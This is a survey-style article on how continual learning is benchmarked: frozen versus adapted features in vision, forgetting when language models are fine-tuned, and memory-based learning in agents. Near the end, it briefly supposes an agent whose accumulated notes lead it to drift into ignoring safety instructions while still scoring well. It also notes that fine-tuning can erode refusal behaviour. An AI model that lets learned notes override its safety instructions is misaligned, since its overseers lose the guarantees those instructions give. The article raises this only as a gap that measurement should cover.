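Pretraining still helps when the overlapping classes are removed. With a network pretrained on only the other 611 classes, the replay method DER++ averaged 66.9% over five experiments, compared with 46.9% without pretraining. PASS, which stores no old images, rose from 32.4% to 68.3%. Much of the benefit must therefore come from general features, although these results don't show how much more the overlapping classes would have added.

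Researchers chose the newer datasets to be harder for networks trained on ImageNet, each in a different way:

- ImageNet-R has about 30,000 images in 200 classes. The classes overlap completely with ImageNet's, and only the style is new. According to *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2025), it also includes some hard examples from ImageNet-21K itself, in which case some of the images overlap too.
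- ImageNet-A has about 7,500 photographs, also in 200 ImageNet classes, so the labels are familiar and only the images are difficult.
- CUB-200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Telling similar species apart requires fine detail, but ImageNet also contains many birds, so a pretrained network has had practice.

CUB-200, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R don't test whether a model can learn a kind of object that its pretraining left out. CUB-200 leaves especially little to learn, since classifying by class averages already gives about 85% accuracy, compared with about 90% for joint training of the whole network. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) still uses all three as standard benchmarks.

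### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Class averages are a useful check on whether two papers' results are comparable. On CIFAR-100 they scored 80.7% in Thede et al., 81.3% in Zhou et al., 83.4% in McDonnell et al. and 83.7% in Janson et al. The number and order of tasks don't affect the averages, which leaves the pretrained weights, the image preparation and the method of comparing features to explain the differences. Together these shift the score by three points, as much as many reported improvements.

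The set of pretrained weights, or checkpoint, matters most. Zhou and colleagues describe two popular ViT-B/16 checkpoints. Both were trained on ImageNet-21K, but one was also trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, which includes all the classes in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

In *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how pretraining affects recent methods. They tested ImageNet-R in ten tasks with three checkpoints of the same network, one pretrained on labelled images and two, iBOT and DINO, pretrained without labels. Their own method, DUET, trains freely on each new task and then adjusts the weights to protect both old and new tasks, while InfLoRA restricts updates in advance so that they don't interfere with old tasks.

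| Final accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) | Labelled ImageNet-21K | iBOT | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA | 58.8 | 55.1 | 50.6 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.6 | 68.7 | 65.0 |
| InfLoRA | 74.0 | 69.9 | 67.1 |
| DUET | 75.5 | 70.7 | 65.9 |
| Joint LoRA | 75.2 | 72.6 | 69.1 |

Switching checkpoints changed CODA-Prompt's score by almost eight points, more than the difference between CODA-Prompt and DUET on any one checkpoint. With the DINO checkpoint, InfLoRA overtook DUET.

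The choice of which parameters to train affects the upper baseline as well as the methods. Tan and colleagues say that DUET matches joint training on ImageNet-R, but their joint training updates only a LoRA module. McDonnell and colleagues trained the whole network jointly and reached 86.6%, about 11 points above DUET. DUET also stores up to 2,048 old images, while CODA-Prompt stores none.

Tan and colleagues include no frozen-feature baseline, which makes their CIFAR-100 results harder to interpret. DUET scored 87.2% and sequential LoRA 79.4%. In all four earlier papers, classifying by class averages scored higher than 79.4%, so training on the tasks without protection against forgetting may have been worse than leaving the features frozen.

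How the head is trained can matter even more than the checkpoint. Janson and colleagues report 17.7% on CIFAR-100 for a linear head trained task by task on frozen features. Thede and colleagues report 83.1% for a similar method that masks the outputs of other tasks during training. Masking limits recency bias, which probably explains most of the difference.

Two further conditions, how test images are batched and how a dataset is split, are easy to overlook. The survey *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2024) calls for predictions that don't depend on which test images are processed together, because a batch drawn from a single task can reveal that task. Papers also split CUB-200 differently. *Mixture of Noise for Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) trains on 9,430 images, while *Compensating Distribution Drifts* uses an even split, which leaves about 5,900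 for training.

### Poor tests or a good solution?

These benchmarks may mostly measure the quality of the starting features. *Random Representations* argues this by comparing its frozen-feature classifier with joint training of the whole network. The classifier reached 97% of the joint model's accuracy on CUB-200, 93% on CIFAR-100, 75% on ImageNet-R and 60% on ImageNet-A. The paper concludes that standard benchmarks leave limited room for better feature learning.

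The other interpretation is that a good frozen network is the practical answer. It needs no stored images, learns each class in a single pass, and can't lose its features. A company adding products to a recognition system has no reason to prefer a method that changes the network and scores lower. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) uses the same class averages to classify skin lesions, a specialised task where such a system could be useful.

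McDonnell and colleagues' results show that what a benchmark measures depends on its dataset. Joint training of the whole network beat their best classifier on unchanged features by 20.9 points on Cars, 14.8 on ImageNet-R and 12.6 on ImageNet-A, but by only 4.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on CUB-200. On VTAB it was slightly worse. A high score on CUB-200 or VTAB is therefore almost no evidence that a method can improve features over a sequence of tasks. Better features would help a great deal on Cars and ImageNet-R.

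Much of that help can come from the first task alone. Adapting the features to the first task and then freezing them closed more than half of the gap on Cars and about 40% of the gap on ImageNet-R. That leaves about nine points on each benchmark to gain from learning features on the later tasks.

Thede and colleagues give the best evidence that continuing to adapt is worthwhile. OnlyPrompt, which trains on every task, beat class averages on seven of their nine datasets, including by 18.8 points on ImageNet-R. But a linear head on frozen features accounted for 12.7 of those points, so only 6.1 came from changing the features. On CUB-200, class averages beat OnlyPrompt by 3.7 points. Thede and colleagues attribute this to recency bias in the trained head, which does more damage when different tasks contain similar species.

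Frozen features fail when they leave out what distinguishes the new classes. If a network gives an image and its mirror image identical features, no classifier built on those features can tell a left-handed screw from a right-handed one. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) constructs a similar counterexample, in which feature extraction prevents correct classification. *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) found a practical case in industrial inspection, where reusing a pretrained network's final features doesn't work well. Its remedy uses features from several levels of the network, so the earlier layers may retain some of the missing information.

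### Tests that would force the features to change

A test of continual feature learning needs a large gap in performance between joint training of the whole network and the best classifier on frozen features. Researchers should measure this gap directly, because how much the images differ from ImageNet doesn't reliably predict it. Thede and colleagues found that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are about equally far from ImageNet by a standard measure. But adding trainable parameters stopped helping at about 38,000 on ImageNet-R and was still helping at 154,000 on ImageNet-A.

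The frozen classifier also has to be strong. On Cars, a linear head trained jointly on frozen features scored 51.7%, which would suggest a gap of 35 points. RanPAC's classifier scored 66.0% with the same kind of features, so 14 of those points were due to the weaker linear head.

If researchers controlled the pretraining data, they could tell what the model had to learn during the benchmark. The 611-class network is one way to do this. *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining* (2023) instead pretrains prompt methods only on the first task of the sequence, such as 50 classes, before testing them on the rest.

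Finally, later tasks must require features that the model can't learn from the first task. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) combines seven datasets, including birds, cars, flowers and food, and splits each into two tasks. In their LibContinual library, Li and colleagues mix classes from different domains within every task, so that a model can't use the domain to guess the task. But the first task then includes samples from every domain, which could make it easier to adapt the model once and then freeze it.

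Giving each task its own domain avoids this. On DomainNet, where each task shows the same classes in a different style, adapting RanPAC to the first task raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, compared with 11.5 points on Cars.

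## How are language models and agents tested for continual learning?

A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 can forget only what it learned from the benchmark, but a language model can also lose abilities it had before the first task, such as doing arithmetic, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can damage any of these abilities without lowering the model's scores on the benchmark's own tasks.

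Many systems built on language models also learn without fine-tuning, by keeping notes or past conversations and rereading them later. Researchers therefore need a way to measure learning when the weights never change.

### What fine-tuning can damage

TRACE, released in 2023, was an early benchmark for the first problem. It takes an aligned model, meaning one already trained to follow instructions and behave safely, and fine-tunes it on a sequence of tasks drawn from eight datasets. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, describe its measures. Two of them, average performance and backward transfer (BWT), cover the task sequence. Three more track changes in general ability, instruction following and safety. Such a change can be written as

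Δ = (1/M) Σᵢ [g(T,i) − g(0,i)], with i running from 1 to M,

where g(0,i) is the original model's score on the ith of M outside tests and g(T,i) is its score after the last task. Suppose a model learns all eight tasks and forgets none of them, but its average on outside reasoning tests falls from 60% to 45%. Its BWT is zero, and only the Δ of −15 points reveals the damage.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tested on TRACE showed all three kinds of damage. It also notes that developers now train a model in several rounds after pretraining, and that each round can erode what earlier rounds achieved. Some of the loss may be easy to reverse, since Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning can disrupt a model's use of knowledge it still has.

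Running many outside tests after every update is expensive, so Paula and colleagues tried a cheaper check. They used LoRA to train three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three of TRACE's datasets, with 500 examples from each. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After each task, they gave the model a fixed set of reference questions that it never trained on, and measured how far its predictions had moved from the original model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

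D = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p₀(y)],

where p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to y as the next token, p(y) is the updated model's probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and the updated model gives them 60% and 40%. Both models answer "yes", so accuracy stays the same, but D rises from 0 to 0.31.

The arithmetic task consistently caused the largest shift, and Google's Gemma 3 shifted more than the other two models. Paula and colleagues also found harmful changes that the task scores alone didn't show. However, a model that corrects its mistakes on the reference questions also diverges from the original. High divergence is therefore a good reason to run the full tests, but it can't show whether the model got worse.

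### Task order and computation

In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test how much the order of tasks matters. The benchmark has ten medical text datasets covering question answering, fact checking, finding relations such as drug interactions, and two kinds of document classification. They trained T5-base, a 222-million-parameter language model, on all ten datasets in eight orders and compared 11 training strategies. The table shows results for eight of these strategies, averaged over the eight orders. The last column is learning accuracy (LA), the average score on each task just after the model learns it, calculated from the other figures assuming BWT has its usual definition.

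| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Lowest and highest order | BWT | LA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 28.5 | 19.4 to 36.2 | −46.1 | 70.0 |
| O-LoRA | 42.1 | 35.1 to 47.6 | −34.4 | 73.1 |
| EWC | 48.1 | 41.3 to 56.2 | −26.3 | 71.8 |
| L2 penalty | 59.1 | 51.9 to 69.9 | −16.6 | 74.0 |
| Replay | 60.3 | 58.1 to 63.6 | −10.7 | 69.9 |
| GEM | 70.9 | 66.8 to 73.7 | −4.3 | 74.7 |
| Adapters | 72.5 | 72.0 to 73.3 | – | – |
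| Joint training | 76.1 | 75.2 to 77.0 | – | – |

The first six methods learned new tasks about equally well, with LA between 70% and 75%, so most of the 42-point spread in final accuracy comes from forgetting. O-LoRA still forgot a great deal, even though it gives each task its own LoRA module. Adapters are also small sets of added weights, but here each task's set is kept separate, so later training can't overwrite it.

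Testing only one task order could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. The L2 penalty beat replay by nine points in the eighth order but lost to it by almost five in the first. GEM beat the adapters by 1.7 points in the eighth order but trailed them by 5.9 in the seventh.

Forward transfer also depended on the task order, but hardly at all on the method. Every method scored between −20 and −22 in the second order and between −32 and −36 in the seventh. Forward transfer is therefore of little use for choosing between methods such as plain fine-tuning and ten-task replay.

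Zeng and colleagues also report how many hours of graphics processor time each method needs. Adapters preserved the most accuracy per hour. Replay protected old tasks well but took more processor time, and the penalties gave limited benefit. Models forgot the most on labelling articles with several overlapping topics, and less on multiple-choice questions and on naming the relation between two things.

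The ranking may not hold for other models. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen-0.6B, a more modern design, using one task order and half as many passes over the data. Under these conditions, plain fine-tuning, which has no protection against forgetting, scored 23.2% on T5-base and 41.4% on Qwen-0.6B. GEM, which had nearly matched the adapters in the original test, scored 68.8% on T5-base but 38.2% on Qwen-0.6B, below plain fine-tuning.

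### When does learning require forgetting?

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, separate two causes of forgetting, missing old data and a lack of room in the model. Developers often can't replay a language model's pretraining data, because it is too large or its owner hasn't released it. But a language model can write text that resembles what it learned from. Marek and colleagues therefore save a copy of the model before fine-tuning, have it generate text, and minimise

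L = L_new + λ L_replay.

L_new is the loss on the new data. In the version that worked best, L_replay is the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on the generated text. This penalty discourages changes to the model's outputs, much as Learning without Forgetting does for images.

The first experiment with this method used a model with 2 million parameters, which learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier task. Training it directly on examples generated by the saved copy prevented any forgetting.

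In a larger test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The model generated its own replay text from only the marker that begins a document, producing things like medical abstracts, fairy tales and Python code. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Training the model to predict text from another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn that unfamiliar text. These tests don't cover instruction following or safety, and text that resembles pretraining data may not protect either one.

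To study capacity, Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the penalty. According to earlier estimates, language models store two to four bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Training on 100 billion tokens had probably filled that capacity.

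Marek and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss and found that larger ones forgot less. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, forgetting instead got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, because a larger model that starts with higher scores can lose more points, and matching the starting loss removes that difference.

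In the same study, LoRA did not reliably prevent forgetting. When a 205-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on mathematical text, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Smaller training steps reduced forgetting, but the model needed many more of them. With replay, it could take large steps and still keep most of its old performance.

These experiments don't test whether a model can keep learning over many rounds, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' results suggest that this ability eventually declines.

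### Measuring learning when the weights stay fixed

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a database or a command line. It can learn without changing its weights if information from one task is still available in the next. In the simplest design, the whole history stays in the context, the text the model reads before it responds. Other designs have the model write notes, or store short memories and retrieve the relevant ones.

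A rising score isn't enough to show that such an agent has learned, since the later tasks may have been easier. A high score isn't enough either, because the model may have known how to do the tasks from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain on problem t is

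g(t) = r(t, with memory) − r(t, without memory),

where r is the reward, a score for how well the system did. The difficulty of the problem affects both terms, so it cancels.

Suppose model A's average reward is 0.70 without memory and 0.76 with it, while model B's rises from 0.30 to 0.58. Model B gains more, 0.28 compared with 0.06, but A still does the work better. The gain is the more useful measure for studying learning, but the choice of which system to use should depend on the reward.

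To average over tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (mean reward with memory − mean reward without) / (maximum reward − mean reward without).

This gives 0.06/0.30 = 20% for A and 0.28/0.70 = 40% for B. The division can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If A had reached 0.85, its normalised gain would be 50%, higher than B's, although its raw gain would still be smaller.

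The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 301 problems in six domains. Each domain contains a hidden regularity that the agent can discover only by working on the problems. Two or three experts checked that each was realistic and learnable. The last column below gives the normalised gain, which is calculated from raw scores, for the system with the highest average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context.

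| Domain | Problems | What the agent can learn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and price effects in three stores | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | How an unfamiliar database names and stores things | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Software bugs | 19 | The layout and test commands of two projects | 23% |
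| Disease survival | 20 | Risk factors shared by five biased studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 3% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the 25.4% average gain. Gains are also larger on tasks where keeping a record helps a lot. In radio monitoring, for example, an agent improves by listing every channel it has seen, because some fall silent for long periods. No system did well on the survival task, which requires combining evidence from studies that measured different things in different patients.

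### Does a memory system help?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than using systems built to manage memory. The table shows their averages for the two models they tested most widely. Reward is also normalised so that GPT-5.4 without memory scores zero. Mem0 stores and retrieves short memories, ACE keeps a playbook of lessons, and Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that shorten their history when it gets too long.

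| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Notes | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
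| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.30 |

That conclusion is fair for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but too strong for Mem0, which gained as much as the full history did with the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes did slightly better than the full history, although the margins of error overlap. The sequences are also short (12 to 120 problems), and a system that keeps everything has an advantage until the history outgrows the context.

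Memory can make an agent much worse at a task. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 big blinds per hand without memory but only 1.0 when it kept notes (a big blind is the larger of the game's two forced bets). Gemini 3.1 Pro won 0.4 per hand without memory and 0.6 with its full history. Memory therefore helped Gemini and hurt Sonnet, although Sonnet still won more per hand with its notes than Gemini did with its history.

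The gains from memory are less certain than the published margins of error imply. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and the margins don't include the chance variation in that single run. On the software bugs, GPT-5.4's total reward without memory ranged from 8.1 to 10.0, depending on which memory system had been switched off. ACE ended with a higher reward than Mem0 (11.6 compared with 11.1) but had a smaller gain (1.6 compared with 3.0), because its run without memory scored higher.

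Results on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard may also differ from those in the paper. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.7 with an average reward of 0.183, just behind Sonnet's 0.196, while the paper reports 10.2% for Opus and 22.3% for Sonnet.

### How agents fail to learn

Some agents overreact to the latest result. In one sales run with a constant underlying growth rate, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and raised its forecast for 2039 from 228 to 499.

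Other agents don't use the information they have from earlier tasks. By the fifteenth survival problem, one agent had seen three earlier studies that measured variables missing from the current one. It dismissed the 28 patient groups defined by those variables as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same survival rates. Its reward was 0.005, about what it would have got by ignoring all differences between patients.

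Agents may also rely on old knowledge for too long. Halfway through the database questions, a migration renames tables and changes how the database stores some values. An agent that still uses its earlier notes will write queries that fail or return outdated values.

Asawa and colleagues divide the gain into stability and plasticity. When a task changes, for example after the database migration, they count the gain on the first problem as stability, because the agent has only its earlier experience to draw on, and the gain on the remaining problems as plasticity. Sonnet's learning was most stable with notes, while Claude Code and agents given full histories adapted faster.

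These terms differ in meaning from their counterparts in the accuracy matrix. Stability here means how useful old experience is on a changed problem, which is closer to forward transfer. Only two of the 40 database questions count towards stability. The poker task tests memory in a more familiar way, because two of the opponents return after the agent has played against others.

Later benchmarks control more carefully how tasks relate to each other. AGENTCL, which researchers at Ohio State released in June 2026, also scores plasticity, stability and generalisation separately. EmbodiedCLBench (2026) gives an agent in a simulated environment two basic tasks to practise, then a harder task related to both. It compares the agent's performance on the harder task with and without that practice. A lack of improvement is easier to interpret if the practice tasks are known to be relevant.

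### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

EBR-bench, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether agents get better with practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in the part of the game that the benchmark uses. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably hadn't learned it in training. Agents play repeatedly, take notes and know that only their last games count.

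Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games, and all stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. Newer models scored higher than those from a year before only because they started higher.

The agents' most noticeable weaknesses were taking too much damage and exploring too little. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage, random play loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Players can build 32 broad types of deck, and the best may score twice as much as the worst, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the agents a player's strategic advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5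 more objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

Epoch AI then added a control much like the one in Continual Learning Bench. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page describes two groups of agents. One plays ten games, while the other plays only two and is told to score as highly as possible straight away. The learning score is the difference between the best results from each group's last two games. In July, these scores were negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

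Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had since got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning than the discovery of a single trick. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten games than after two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names three even newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten games.

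The July finding was therefore true of the models Epoch AI tested then, but it no longer describes the best ones. Familiarity with the game alone can't easily explain the new gains, because a model that already knew how to play would also do better in the two-game test. The learning score doesn't show what caused the gains. They might come from better notes, better use of those notes, or better summaries of the game so far, which agents rely on when their context fills up.

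The comparison with people is less exact. Epoch AI recruited 15 players, 13 of whom finished, and compared their last two games with their first two. The players knew that their first games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard to score in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records of their play.

The set-up also affects the results. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, argued in July that EBR-bench made learning unnecessarily difficult. Agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant stories, so the auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. Scores also depend on when an agent summarises its history. With earlier summaries, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, while Claude Fable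 5 scored 12 points lower.

Other tests did find improvement in mid-2026. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, let agents work on 134 tasks for 12 hours each. It fitted their average score after t hours with the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the eventual ceiling and t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it. For Opus 4.8, S_max was 0.55, t_mid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93, so its score rose from about 0.30 after one hour to 0.51 after 12. This was the same model that hadn't improved at Earthborne Rangers. But an agent that spends longer on a task can improve its answer simply by doing more work, whereas in EBR-bench every game starts again from the beginning.

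Agents still struggle with more realistic work. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) gives them ladders of office tasks with feedback. Feedback and revision improved most systems but didn't consistently help them finish an entire ladder.

### Does learning in context count?

Asawa and colleagues allow any mechanism for continual learning, as long as experience improves later results. One can object that an agent with good notes hasn't learned anything, because its weights haven't changed and the ability disappears if someone deletes the notes. Hou and colleagues argue that the older definition reflects the field's early conditions, when learning happened during training, by gradient descent, and in the weights. They would also count memories and stored skills if the change persists, but not thinking longer about one question, which leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

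*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) offers a way to compare the two kinds of learning directly. It defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. It tests every method on the same sequence of stages, with a fixed compute budget for each stage. Between stages, a method may change the weights, the instructions or an external memory. An accuracy matrix records the results, with an extra row for the original model.

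The experiments tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the best version, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement was gone after the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation, which fine-tunes the model while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version, finished at or above the original model's accuracy on all three tasks.

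A system can forget catastrophically without any change to its weights. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that as agents were given more tools, skills and specialist agents, they began to fail at tasks they had previously solved, even when they carried no experience from one stage to the next. In the worst case, backward transfer (BWT) was −34.7%. This kind of forgetting is easier to undo than forgetting caused by weight changes. A developer can restore earlier instructions or remove the new tools, but can't remove one task's effect from a set of weights without having saved an earlier copy.

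*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also tests whether a model can replace outdated facts. It uses 500 facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, along with facts that stayed the same to check for forgetting. The paper calls the failure to let go of outdated facts "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning adapted best to the changes but was sensitive to noisy rewards. The distillation methods, which had done well on the first test, struggled to update old facts. When agents worked through chains of related actions, a playbook in the context and fine-tuning both helped, but success still fell as the chains grew longer.

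The paper concludes that changing the prompt is not enough in most situations, which call for "actual learning". That is reasonable for the methods and the 8-billion-parameter model it tested. But larger models may make much better use of their context, and the gains on EBR-bench came from models whose weights never changed. The results on Continual Learning Bench don't settle the question either, because Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights. None of these experiments compared prompt changes with weight updates on the strongest models.

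Learning in context should count as continual learning when the goal is to measure whether a system improves as it works. A benchmark still needs to report where the system stores what it learned, because that affects how much it can store, how much compute each later answer takes and how easily someone can correct a mistake.

### What researchers want from new benchmarks

Twenty-three researchers discussed these problems at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, in October 2025. In their report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues), they describe current benchmarks as often artificial and insufficient. They call for tests with realistic limits on computation, based on real uses such as adapting to one person over time, working with other agents, improving from a model's own output, and removing private or dangerous knowledge.

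Testing everything a language model can do may cost more than fine-tuning it, so the participants asked for smaller sets of tests that still cover a broad range of abilities, and for ways to detect forgetting from changes in the weights or features. Paula and colleagues' reference questions are a step toward this. Full evaluations of agents are also expensive, and five runs of ACE on Continual Learning Bench cost more than $300.

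According to the same report, some kinds of forgetting matter more than others. Losing a few facts may be harmless in a model that can look them up, but losing its reasoning ability or safe behaviour would not be. A single average hides this difference, so separate scores like those in TRACE are still useful. The newer agent benchmarks measure learning more carefully than TRACE did, but their main scores are task rewards and gains. An agent whose notes gradually led it to ignore safety instructions could still score highly.

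The participants expect future systems to combine both kinds of learning. A model would adapt quickly by adding notes to its context, then occasionally distill them into its weights so that the context didn't keep growing. Testing such a system would require measuring its performance before the transfer, after it, and again with the notes removed. If performance collapsed without the notes, the transfer had failed. If old abilities declined after the transfer, the system would be forgetting as fine-tuned models do.
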